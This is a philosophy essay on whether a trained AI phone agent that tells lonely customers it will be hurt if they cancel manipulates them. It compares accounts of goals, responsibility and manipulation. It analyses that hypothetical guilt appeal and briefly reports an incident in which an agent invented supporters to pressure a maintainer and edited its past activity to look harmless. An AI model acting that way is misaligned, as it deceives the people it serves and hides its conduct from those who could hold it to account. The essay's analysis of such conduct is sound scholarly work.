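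In version A, the patchwork is the most serious of these considerations. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise regard instability as perhaps the greatest threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to models. One reply they suggest is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own goals, which fits a complaint about a single call. The goal's outside origin is less of a worry, because the clerk's goal also came from outside, through a bonus scheme, and we still call it his. The lack of memory matters little to whether the agent had a goal during the call, though it may affect whether anyone can hold it responsible afterwards.

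Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had noted that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with the early chatbot ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more lasting impression may only be a stronger illusion. They are right that an impression proves little, but Lederman and Mahowald rely on a comparison of explanations. ELIZA fails that test because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than treating it as a thinker. Lederman and Mahowald see no similarly tractable alternative for language models.

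### Whether the goal depends on who is looking

One objection is that a goal which depends on an interpreter's convenience cannot settle whether anyone did wrong. The company's engineer might have a tool that predicts every word the agent will say from its parameters, so that she doesn't need to ascribe goals to it. The customer's lawyer has no such tool and does need to. If the agent has a goal only relative to people who need to ascribe one, then for the lawyer it was trying to keep the customer, and for the engineer it wasn't trying to do anything. But whether it did wrong surely can't depend on who is interpreting it.

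Plain instrumentalists have no good answer to this, because they have said nothing about the agent itself that could support a verdict. Mild realists do, because whether an ascription predicts well is not up to the person who makes it, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpreters can be wrong. Someone in antiquity may have thought that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This was a bad explanation even then, because there is no independent way to say when an apple wants to fall. The pattern in the agent's calls also remains when the engineer switches on her tool. If she ran it on a thousand imaginary customers, she would find that the agent drops appeals that fail and tries others, which is what the lawyer was describing.

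Whether a system has goals still depends partly on the observer. How tractable an explanation is depends on who is making the predictions, and a being with unlimited computing power would find every explanation tractable. So we partly choose where to draw the line between systems that have goals and systems that don't, and thermostats will probably stay near it. A judge should be reluctant to reach a serious verdict about a system that close to the line.

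### Two goals that predict equally well

A harder problem arises if two ascriptions predict the calls equally well but suggest different verdicts. Suppose that on the first, the agent aims to make customers feel guilty, because guilty customers stay. On the second, it aims for a database entry marking the account as active, and says whatever tends to come before such an entry. The first agent sounds like the clerk at his worst, while the second sounds like a machine that hardly takes the customer into account. If the verdict depends on the goal and the evidence doesn't favour either one, the judge seems free to choose the verdict by choosing which goal to ascribe.

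Further tests will often distinguish between two such goals. The tester could have the account marked as active whatever the customer decides, and tell the agent so. An agent that wanted only to have the account marked as active should then stop trying to persuade her.

There may be other pairs that no test could separate. Frankish compares the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv with the belief that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use in the chat game. He suspects that the two would predict exactly the same replies, and that on a shallow theory they are two notations for one thing. A mild realist should treat goals the same way. If two goals would predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, the agent does not have one rather than the other, and a verdict that follows from only one description depends on a choice of words.

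The judge can still use what the descriptions have in common. Both imply that the agent talked about hurt because such talk tends to keep accounts open, regardless of whether it was true or the customer had any reason to stay. She therefore knows a good deal about the agent, but she cannot conclude that it was specifically trying to make the customer feel guilty.

List would instead say that predictive success is only evidence, so one of two equally successful hypotheses may be true and the other false, and the judge doesn't know which. She might then want an expert to examine the model's internals. Until someone does, she is in much the same position as before, because she can't rely on a goal when the evidence for a rival goal is just as good.

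### Parity with human goals

Anyone who dismisses the agent's goal as merely ascribed has to explain how the clerk's goal is different. Dennett thinks the two are the same kind of thing. On his view, people count as believers because the intentional stance works on them, and in a passage that List quotes, he describes a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If goals of this sort can't support a moral judgement, neither can the clerk's, so the objection would also rule out moral judgements that rest on people's goals.

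The argument doesn't work against the many philosophers who reject Dennett's account of human beings. They can say that the clerk has a genuine intention, while the agent has only a pattern that helps us predict its behaviour. But the argument does show that anyone who accepts Dennett's account of people can't dismiss a machine's goals just because someone had to ascribe them.

The same method can also give different results for a person and an AI system. Frankish considers whether we should interpret people, too, as merely playing the chat game. If they did nothing but talk, he says, perhaps we should. But people do much more than talk, and to make sense of all their behaviour we have to ascribe many more desires to them. The clerk spends his bonus, avoids thinking about the customer on the way home, and may refuse to use the sentence again. This could be evidence of greed, unease or contempt.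 The agent's behaviour, as far as anyone has described it, is confined to the calls, and is evidence of little beyond the goal of keeping customers.

Frankish also thinks that people have two types of beliefs and desires: a basic type they share with other animals, and a type that involves a commitment made in language, as when someone accepts a claim and from then on reasons from it. So one could accept Dennett's account of the basic type and still hold, consistently with the parity argument, that responsibility requires the second type.

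### Keshet's demand for commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes commitment the centre of his case against holding language models responsible. In order, his premises are:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to attribute its actions to itself.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
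4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to attribute actions to themselves, so they lack this free will.

He concludes that such systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Someone who deliberately deceives another person expresses a commitment to a course of action, however bad, and can be blamed for it, whereas someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure expresses no such commitment. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on outside interpretation. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog and means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people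 who designed and use it. Attributing an action to oneself means taking it as one's own, as people do when they admit to having broken a promise.

Keshet supports his premise about transformers partly by describing how they are trained. He says models learn to predict the next token of existing text, always from the real preceding text and never from their own output. Sampling, the partly random selection of each token, "is not used during training", he writes, and happens only when the model is in use. He infers that models pick up statistical regularities in language without grasping meaning.

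This describes the first stage of training well enough, but it does not fit models that developers then train by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, which it normally produces by sampling. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that developers use such training, with ratings from people or other AI systems, to make products like ChatGPT and Claude. The agent in version A learned to talk about hurt from the effects of its own words on people, which is quite different from learning a regularity in how people write.

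The difference also bears on what the agent's internal states are about. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss teleosemantic theories, which hold that a state's content depends on what a selection process selected it for. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because toads with that state caught more flies. On these theories, the state would be about such objects even if no biologist had ever studied a toad. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process. If they are right, one of the agent's states could be about customers leaving even if nobody interpreted it that way. Keshet can answer that the state still means nothing to the agent. But he would then be using "intrinsic" to mean more than "independent of interpreters", and he gives a judge no way to check for this further property.

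Keshet also says that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how these models work, and that statistical correlations govern their behaviour, rather than the responsiveness to reasons that would be needed. List's levels of description answer this well. One could also describe the clerk's neurons completely without mentioning reasons, and it wouldn't follow that he had none. If the agent drops its appeal to hurt on hearing that the appeal annoyed the customer, then what it heard affects what it does, even though a calculation carries this out. Keshet could fairly reply that responding to a consideration is less than recognising it as a reason. That may be so, but a statistical mapping doesn't show that recognition is missing.

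In an appendix, he replies to the intentional stance. Ascribing beliefs to a system is a way to model and predict it, he says, but does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system or that the system is the author of its actions. His point about meaning works against plain instrumentalists, but it assumes a distinction that mild realists reject, between having a belief and behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by ascribing it. His point about authorship is stronger, because even List, who thinks some AI systems may well be real agents, requires more than agency for responsibility.

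So only one part of Keshet's argument survives, the demand that a responsible agent be able to take an act as its own and answer for it. His example is a model that says people ought to keep their promises and then, in another conversation, justifies breaking them. People contradict themselves too, but one can point out the contradiction and expect them to give up one of the claims. An agent that starts every call with no memory of earlier ones may give up a claim when a customer complains and not know by the next call that it did so. If the customer in version B rings back, the clerk can defend what he said or apologise for it, whereas in version A a new instance answers and can at best read a transcript of what another instance said.

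Longer-running agents make this less clear-cut. The agent in the UK AISI incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone objected, so it was evidently tracking which acts people could trace to it. Owning an act requires such tracking, among other things, although the agent used it to avoid being held accountable.

### Véliz's demand for sentience

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they are not sentient. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences, and Véliz argues that algorithms function like zombies. On this view, one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. An algorithm that feels nothing can at most have a list of "values", perhaps with numerical weights. It does not value anything, so it can't act for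 moral reasons.

Her argument applies especially well to version A, because the agent said that it would be hurt. On her view, if nothing has ever hurt the agent, it did not understand this claim or what it was doing to a lonely person by making it.

It is less clear that moral understanding always needs the matching experience. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can know that they shouldn't break someone's arm. Véliz could reply that these people have suffered in other ways, through grief or fear, and that she is talking about entities that feel nothing at all. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her claim hard to test, since every being that we are confident has moral understanding also has feelings. *Are current AIs moral agents?* denies that moral agency requires sentience, but still concludes that current systems are not moral agents, on the grounds that they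 cannot bear responsibility.

Someone could accept List's whole account of agency and still agree with Véliz about who is accountable. List seems to disagree with her, because he thinks a system could have free will without experiencing anything. But he also says that responsibility requires moral cognition, and he doesn't say whether moral cognition requires feeling.

Her requirement and Keshet's are both requirements for being responsible, but the customer's complaint is about more than responsibility. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, and places the responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. It would take a separate argument to show that a speaker must have feelings, or be able to own its acts, to manipulate someone.

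## Telling manipulation from merely harmful influence

The customer in the subscription case pays for the same six unwanted months whether the agent, the clerk or the recording tells her that it will be hurt, so a judge can't use the harm to determine which of them, if any, manipulated her. Manipulation doesn't require harm either. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, although it benefits the patient.

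Philosophers disagree about what manipulation requires. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), to which many later accounts respond, lists cases as different as outright lies, temptation and a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. *Online manipulation*, a survey chapter by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, reports that some philosophers doubt such cases have a common core. A judge can't wait for philosophers to agree, but she can work out which verdicts depend on the choice of account and where the ascribed goal makes a difference.

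### The influencer's mind

On Noggle's account, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters. The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer thinks apply to her, just as whether someone is lying depends on what he believes is true.

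The clerk in version B manipulates the customer by this standard, because he is trying to make her believe something he thinks is false. Showing that the agent in version A has the goal of preventing cancellations isn't enough to show that it manipulates her. A tester would also have to show that the agent believes that the sentence about being hurt is false, or that a customer in her position has no reason to feel guilty. The agent may have no view about how customers ought to feel, in which case it isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's account.

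Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that judging manipulation by the influencer's own ideals gives the wrong results for people too. He imagines Egon, who values only satisfying his own desires and believes other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. On this account, the more self-serving someone's idea of what is good for others, the harder it is to call him manipulative, which seems backwards.

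The account can also condemn the wrong acts. Werner describes a racist school principal who thinks it would be best for a certain student to remain uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he is more helpful and respectful to her than he thinks appropriate. Since he is moving her away from what he considers her ideal state, his kindness counts as manipulation. Noggle could accept some of these results, since he says people who sulk for attention are not being manipulative if they believe they are entitled to it. It is much harder to accept that the principal manipulates the student by treating her well.

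Werner adds a practical objection, that people can hardly ever tell whether someone is manipulating them, because they would need to know the influencer's ideals. Detection is especially hard with language model agents, whose beliefs seem to shift with the prompt. Werner also objects that the account gives influencers little guidance, since it doesn't say how far they should put themselves in the other person's place when they ask what would be ideal for her. Noggle later suggested using objective standards for questions of public policy and keeping the influencer's ideals for judging individuals. A complaint about a system that talks to thousands of customers is arguably a policy question, so under Noggle's proposal an objective standard would apply, and it wouldn't depend on what the agent thinks is ideal. Werner objects that dividing the standards this way would leave two concepts of manipulation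 with no systematic link between them.

Werner criticizes Noggle, and his criticism mostly doesn't apply to Marcia Baron's account. In a 2014 chapter on the *mens rea* (guilty mind) of manipulation, Baron says that a manipulator must intend to get another person to do something and have too little concern for that person as an agent, someone who makes their own decisions. The influencer doesn't get to decide how much concern is enough, so Egon does manipulate people on Baron's account.

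The ascribed goal may supply the intent that Baron requires. The agent's goal is to get customers to stay, and it would probably count as intending this under Carroll and colleagues' behavioural definition. A judge who thinks that only a genuine intention counts can still object.

The requirement about concern is more difficult. The agent shows no concern for the customer's ability to make up her own mind, but that counts as insufficient concern only if the agent ought to have had some. A kettle shows no concern either, and this isn't a failing, because there is no concern a kettle ought to have. The judge therefore needs a reason to think the agent ought to have had some concern for the customer, and a goal that predicts the agent's behaviour doesn't provide one.

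She could take the standard from the job instead. Whatever handles a cancellation should leave the decision to the customer, and the agent falls short of this as a bridge can fall short of a building code. A tester could measure the shortfall, for example by counting how often the agent keeps pressing customers who have calmly repeated their request. But a building code places requirements on builders, and it would be odd to say that the bridge had neglected its duty. Baron seems to have a failing of the influencer in mind. Werner quotes an earlier paper in which Baron says that manipulativeness involves arrogance, including the supposition "that others' decisions are for her to make". The clerk could be arrogant in this way, but the tests provide no evidence that the agent supposes anything about whose decision it is.

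Kate Manne's account requires less self-knowledge, because she allows that people can manipulate from motives they are unaware of. In a workshop draft, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, she holds that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, but that the person need not act quite deliberately or see clearly what she is doing. A man who sulks whenever his wife is about to see her friends may sincerely believe that he is tired, while everyone else notices that he recovers as soon as she cancels. They ascribe a motive to him on much the same kind of evidence as a tester uses for the agent, and they would not change their minds because he denied it.

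This makes it easier to count version A as manipulation, since the agent doesn't have to know what it is doing, though it still needs a motive. A mild realist can say that the pattern in its calls amounts to a motive, but a plain instrumentalist can't, because she has claimed only that talk of a goal is useful. Manne also suggests in the draft that manipulative actions express an attitude, roughly that other people are mere playthings. The ascribed goal is weak evidence of such an attitude, since a system can be effective at keeping customers without having any attitude towards them.

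### The influence alone

Patient-centred accounts avoid these difficulties by considering only what the influence does to its target. In her draft, Barnhill kept Noggle's reference to the manipulator's ideals and said that manipulation is intentional. Her 2014 definition drops both. It says that manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context. Werner still groups this account with those that require some kind of guilty mind, but the definition as worded does not require one. Allen Wood similarly takes manipulation to be influence that gets around or subverts a person's rational decision-making.

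A pair of Barnhill's cases helps to show what falling short means. In one, Janice's father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she takes a trip to Brazil, and she feels so guilty that she cancels it. In the other, he repeatedly tells her that she was wrong to embezzle money from her employer, and she feels so guilty that she returns the money. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. The father uses guilt both times, but guilt is an appropriate response to embezzlement and a poor basis for deciding where to travel.

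The customer is in the same position as Janice with her trip. She has no reason to feel guilty about ending a paid service, and the guilt costs her money. On Barnhill's published definition, the influence is therefore manipulative, whoever or whatever produced it. The ascribed goal makes no difference to that classification, so a judge could skip all the testing.

But this goes too far, because it implies that the recording in version C manipulates her too, as do many things that nobody would call manipulative. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give two examples, a streak of mud and a stranger who resembles someone's ex-partner. Either could affect a person in a way that has nothing to do with her reasons. If a woman agrees to something because the man asking looks like her ex-partner, she has been swayed irrationally, and it may turn out badly for her. But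 neither the man's face nor the mud is enough for manipulation. An intention is the obvious candidate for what is missing in these cases.

### Why the behaviour occurs

Pepp and colleagues propose a weaker condition than intention. The behaviour must occur partly because it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, which is the same condition that distinguished the agent from the recording. Neither the mud nor the stranger meets it, since the mud isn't there because of how it affects people, and the stranger doesn't have his face because it makes anyone agree to things. If he learned about the resemblance and cut his hair to look more like the ex-partner, his behaviour would meet the condition.

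The clerk also meets the condition, because he says he will be hurt, expecting this claim to work on a lonely person.

A small change to version C shows that this condition has little to do with goals. Suppose the company's software plays ten different recordings to callers at random, counts the cancellations after each, and after a month keeps only the one with the fewest, which is the recording about being hurt. Ascribing a goal to this recording still wouldn't help predict anything. But customers now hear it because of its effect on them, so under this condition it manipulates them.

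The same reasoning applies to the agent. Part of the evidence for its goal was that it talks about being hurt when lonely customers want to cancel, but not when one is changing her address. Together with the training history, this suggests that the sentence occurs because it keeps people subscribed. The judge can reach her verdict from this without mentioning a goal. The hardest thing for the tester to establish was whether the agent has a goal or only trained reflexes. The judge may not need to know, because training selected the sentence for its effect in either case. It also doesn't matter whether the agent aims to make customers feel guilty or to keep accounts active.

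An agent can also have the goal without meeting the condition. Suppose the agent does aim to prevent cancellations, but says it is hurt only because the company's prompt gives it a sentimental character, and would say the same to a customer changing her address. Its discounts would then be attempts to keep customers, but the remark about being hurt would be a matter of style. The judge therefore needs evidence about why the agent made that remark, not just evidence that it aims to prevent cancellations.

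The ascribed goal is more useful in other cases, such as the UK AISI incident. Nobody has shown that training rewarded the agent for inventing supporters to press a maintainer. The best evidence that it invented them because of their likely effect on him is its plan to delay a supporting message so that the support would seem independent. If that plan explains what the agent did, the influence that such messages tend to have also explains it, through the plan. The ascribed goal then helps to establish the condition, although the condition doesn't mention goals. Since the maintainer refused, this would be an attempt at manipulation. Manne's draft distinguishes behaving manipulatively towards someone from succeeding in manipulating him.

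Whether the condition covers too much depends on what "bypass" means. Barnhill imagines a baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window because the smell draws people in, and a home seller who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer. She counts only the seller as manipulative, though both use the smell for its effect and neither offers an argument. The smell is good evidence about what a bakery sells but poor evidence about a house. If an influence bypasses someone's decision-making only when it moves her without bearing on the decision, the condition covers only the seller. The sentence in version A is like the smell in the house because it has no bearing on whether the customer should keep the service.

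### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defends an account that also doesn't require intention but uses a different explanatory test. On his indifference view, manipulation is influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. Influence can be aimed at a goal simply by having the function of achieving it. In one of his examples, a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking users in, and he thinks this can be so even if no person or group intended it.

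The sentence in version A has a function of this kind. Training selected it because it kept customers, regardless of whether it gave them a reason to stay. Klenk's functional reading of "indifference" requires only that a certain explanation be missing, even though the word suggests an attitude. The judge therefore doesn't have to say that the agent ought to have cared, which avoids the difficulty with Baron's account. The original recording in version C also gives customers no reason to stay, but it doesn't have the function of influencing anyone's decision to cancel.

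In an earlier paper, Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he put the idea as two conditions and held that an influencer who violates either one is manipulating:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer chose the method, it would reveal reasons to the target.

His example is a politician who learns that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, but doesn't care about the environment herself. She meets the second condition because her arguments reveal reasons. She violates the first because she would have used bad arguments if those had worked better. When the agent talks about hurt, it violates both conditions.

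The politician example makes the view hard to apply to version A, because the agent's discounts resemble her arguments. A discount gives a customer who is short of money a real reason to stay. But training favoured discounts because they keep customers, and would presumably have favoured a worthless offer if it had kept more of them. Under the first condition, the discount is therefore manipulative too, as is almost everything else the agent says to keep someone subscribed, even if it is true and relevant.

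Klenk says his view still has to avoid classing generative AI systems (which produce text, images and the like) too broadly as manipulative. Part of its appeal is that it can cover these systems without anyone having to look for intentions. It explains why a fraudster who uses one to write a distressing message is manipulative even if he cares only about the money and not about deceiving people for its own sake. It also covers recommender systems that select whatever keeps people watching, regardless of what the designers intended.

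He tentatively suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had been trying to reveal reasons. This works better for the discount, because a helpful adviser might also have mentioned it, but no adviser trying to give the customer reasons would have claimed to be hurt. The drawback is that the politician does nothing wrong by this test, and Klenk wants to count him as a manipulator. Pepp and colleagues' condition gives a simpler reason not to class the discount as manipulation, which is that a discount worth having doesn't bypass anyone's decision-making. The judge doesn't need to settle this disagreement, since the customer is complaining about the sentence and not about a discount.

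### The verdicts compared

The table gives each account's verdict on whether the speaker manipulated the customer. Barnhill's row uses her published definition.

| Account | A: agent | B: clerk | C: recording | What the ascribed goal adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | Only if it thinks the sentence false or the guilt out of place | Yes | No | Too little, without beliefs about the customer |
| Baron | Only if it ought to have had concern for her | Yes | No | Perhaps the intent |
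| Manne | Only if its goal amounts to a motive | Yes | No | Perhaps the motive |
| Barnhill, Wood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Evidence, at most |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | No | Evidence, at most |

The accounts disagree most about version A. Those in the last two rows give a judge the firmest grounds for counting A as manipulation without also counting version C. Neither requires her to decide whether the agent has genuine intentions or owes anyone concern.

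Someone defending the company could reply that this changes the subject. In ordinary speech, a manipulator is someone who is scheming, so a definition that lets a recording manipulate people gives the word a new meaning. The objection has some force. In their introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk describe the approach of Pepp and colleagues' chapter in that volume as "ameliorative", meaning that it asks what purpose the concept serves. They also mention the option of talking as if machines could manipulate people, even if machines don't literally do so. A definition that serves one purpose, such as finding dangerous systems, may be a poor guide to whom we should accuse of manipulation.

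Barnhill, as Jongepier and Klenk summarise her contribution to the same volume, doubts that the most productive question is whether some online influence really is manipulation. She would ask what concerns people are expressing when they call it that, and whether the influence is problematic for those reasons. In version A, the concern is that a company's system learned to tell lonely people whatever would keep them paying, whether or not it was true. That concern doesn't arise about the original recording, and it would remain if the judge reserved the word "manipulation" for people.

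## Whether an act can be wrong when its author cannot be blamed

People often act wrongly without being blameworthy. So if the company in version A concedes that its agent manipulated the customer, it cannot show that the agent did nothing wrong merely by arguing that nobody can sensibly blame software. But the people who act wrongly without being blameworthy are mostly responsible adults with an excuse, and what is true of them may not be true of something that is never blameworthy for anything.

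### Justification, excuse and exemption

A nurse who smashes a locked cabinet to reach an antidote has a justification, a fact that makes a normally wrong act permissible. J. L. Austin observed in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) that someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility.

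If the nurse with the mislabeled vial acted wrongly, she has an excuse. People disagree about whether she did, partly because "wrong" has more than one sense, as Derek Parfit pointed out. Her act was wrong in the fact-relative sense, since it would have been wrong if she had known all the facts. But it was not wrong in the evidence-relative sense, since all her evidence suggested she had the right drug.

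A small change to the case removes the disagreement. Suppose the pharmacy labelled the vial correctly, but the nurse forgot to read the label in the twentieth hour of a shift she couldn't refuse. She knew she had to read it, and the label would have shown her that this was the wrong drug, so her act was wrong in both senses. If she was exhausted enough, most people would blame whoever drew up the rota rather than her. The patient could still say that she should have checked, and she would probably agree.

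So an act can be wrong even when its author is not to blame. But the nurse's excuse doesn't change what makes the requirement to check labels apply to her, since she understands why nurses check them and usually does so. In explaining why people give up resentment, Peter Strawson distinguished excuses from exemptions, which concern what someone is like in general. An exemption may therefore remove the requirement as well as the blame.

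### Children and animals

A two-year-old who pulls out a patient's drip does harm, but it would be odd to say that he acted wrongly. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that young children and animals can't do right or wrong, however much harm they cause, because they can't use moral principles to decide what to do. On his view, a cat that kills a bird does nothing wrong, because it wasn't required to do anything else.

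A four-year-old is a harder case. Suppose she checks that no adult is listening, then tells her little brother that his hamster will die unless he gives her his pudding. Few people would blame her, but her parents will tell her that it was wrong. Someone who agrees with Regan could treat this as training, like saying "no" to a puppy. But the parents can also explain that what she said wasn't true and that it frightened him, and next week she may apply the explanation to a different lie. Their statement that she did something wrong seems to be simply true.

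If the four-year-old's act is wrong, an author can be exempt from blame and still act wrongly. Neither child is culpable, so culpability can't explain why only the four-year-old did wrong. A better explanation is that she partly understands the requirement and can sometimes act on it.

It is hard to find out whether animals have any such understanding. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) studied the guilty look that many owners take as a sign that their dog knows it has misbehaved. She had owners forbid their dogs a treat and leave the room. The dogs looked guilty mainly when their owners scolded them afterwards, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Apologies from a language model agent need a similar check. If it apologises to every customer who complains, including those it treated properly, its apologies are no evidence that it knows what it did wrong.

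Mark Rowlands goes further than Regan in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), arguing that some animals act from moral motives, such as concern for another animal, without being responsible for what they do. But even if a dog can be kind, it doesn't follow that it has a duty to be.

### Intention and permissibility

In versions A and B the customer hears the same words and loses the same money. If the clerk's act is wrong because of his intention, and the agent has no genuine intention, the agent may not have done anything comparably wrong.

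According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as an end or as a means would be wrong. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing the explosion will kill civilians nearby, and another drops the same bombs to kill the civilians and break the enemy's morale. The same number of people die, but defenders of the doctrine think only the first pilot's bombing is permissible.

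Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked this idea in "Self-Defense" (1991). She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be bizarre to tell him that the answer depends on which deaths or damage he would intend. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining himself. She later made the same point about a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal dose of morphine. If the dose is permissible as pain relief, it doesn't become impermissible because the doctor wants the patient dead.

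Thomson thought people who disagree are confusing a judgement about the act with a judgement about the person. On her view, the doctor is a bad man, but his act is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* makes a similar distinction between theories that assess our choices and theories that assess what kind of people we are.

T. M. Scanlon developed the argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it to criticise how someone decided. People deciding what to do must choose between the actions open to them, but they can't choose which considerations they will find compelling. Intentions seem to matter more than they do, he explained, because they help to predict behaviour. If a man offers to carry your shopping because he wants to see what locks you have, you should refuse, since he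 will probably come back to break in.

An ascribed goal can help us predict what an agent will do as well as a genuine intention can, because we ascribe it for that purpose. If an AI phone agent aims to prevent cancellations, the company should expect it to find another false appeal once someone has blocked the first. The company therefore has a reason to take it off the phone, whether or not it has a mind.

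Scanlon allowed that intentions sometimes directly affect whether an act is permissible. In some cases this is because of what the act means to other people, as when an employer rejects an applicant out of contempt for her race. In others it is because of what people are entitled to assume. For example, someone who feigns friendship to get information deceives the other person about why he is talking to her.

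Version B seems to belong with the feigned friendship. The clerk presents his sentence as a report of a feeling, and the customer may believe him. His insincerity makes this impermissible, and his wish for a bonus matters much less. A clerk who really would be hurt might be unprofessional to say so, but he wouldn't be deceiving her.

The customer makes the same assumption in version A, that the speaker talks of hurt because it would be hurt. This assumption can be false without any intention to deceive, because training favoured the sentence whether or not it was true. On Thomson's and Scanlon's approach, the reasons against saying the sentence are therefore nearly the same in both versions. If only the clerk acted wrongly, it must be because moral requirements apply to him and not to the agent.

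### The reply from double effect

Defenders of double effect reply to the pilot case that a pilot who asks what he may do is choosing a plan, and his intention is part of that plan. If the civilians moved, the pilot who wants to terrorise would have a reason to follow them with his bombs, but the one who wants to destroy the factory would not. Warren Quinn (1989) argued that this matters to the victims because the terror bomber benefits from their presence, whereas the other pilot would do just as well if they were somewhere else. He thought people have a special complaint against someone who uses them in this way.

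A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to favour this side, though it doesn't isolate intention. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Nobody would accept the defence that some bumping was inevitable. But Jones also chose a push and a moment that he could easily have avoided, so the case doesn't show that his intention alone made the act wrong.

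A medical example from the same entry isolates it better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. One surgeon might give the survival rate out of habit and another to steer the patient, using the same words with the same effect. One may well think worse of the surgeon who is steering. But it is hard to believe that it is wrong for her to say a sentence that her colleague may say, at least if both would answer further questions honestly, and this supports Thomson.

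If Quinn is right, the clerk is open to a further objection because the clerk makes use of the customer's loneliness. The objection extends to the agent only if its goal counts as an intention, and perhaps only if it was aiming at the customer's guilt and not just at an active account.

It can be just as unclear what a person is aiming at. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber could claim he doesn't strictly intend the civilians' deaths, since his plan would work just as well if they only seemed dead until the war ended. Quinn answered that the bomber still deliberately involves them in his plan in a way that leads to their deaths. Likewise, a judge who accepts that the agent has intentions could say that it deliberately worked on the customer to keep the account open, without deciding whether it wanted her to feel guilty.

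Even if the agent has no intentions, the doctrine of double effect doesn't show that its act was permissible. A defender of the doctrine can agree that the sentence was misleading and took advantage of a lonely person. Both are reasons against saying it, whether the speaker is the clerk or the agent. A judge could also decide that manipulation requires an intention, so that only the clerk manipulated the customer, and still find that neither speaker should have said it.

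### Gibert on what makes manipulation wrong

The wrong in version A may therefore have little to do with its being manipulation. Gibert (2023) defends a general view of this kind in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*. She asks what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong, apart from any further bad effects. Most philosophers answer that it impairs the target's reasoning about what to do, bypasses it or influences it non-rationally. Gibert calls this the Reasoning View and thinks it rests on the mistaken idea that manipulating people is wrong because it stops them from acting autonomously.

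Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to do anything wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), an unpublished reply to her, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters look cheap by comparison and he pays more for them. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that the opponent will take foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

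On Gibert's Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if and only if, and because, it influences the target's practical reasoning, other than by giving her more reasons, in a way that infringes some other right of hers against interference. Parmer reports that Gibert applies this to a case in which Molly, who wants to date Tom, truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled.

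The customer in version A presumably has the same right. She came to think that cancelling would hurt someone, and nobody had good grounds for giving her that idea. The original recording in version C might also infringe the right if callers take it seriously, even though most accounts don't count the recording as manipulation.

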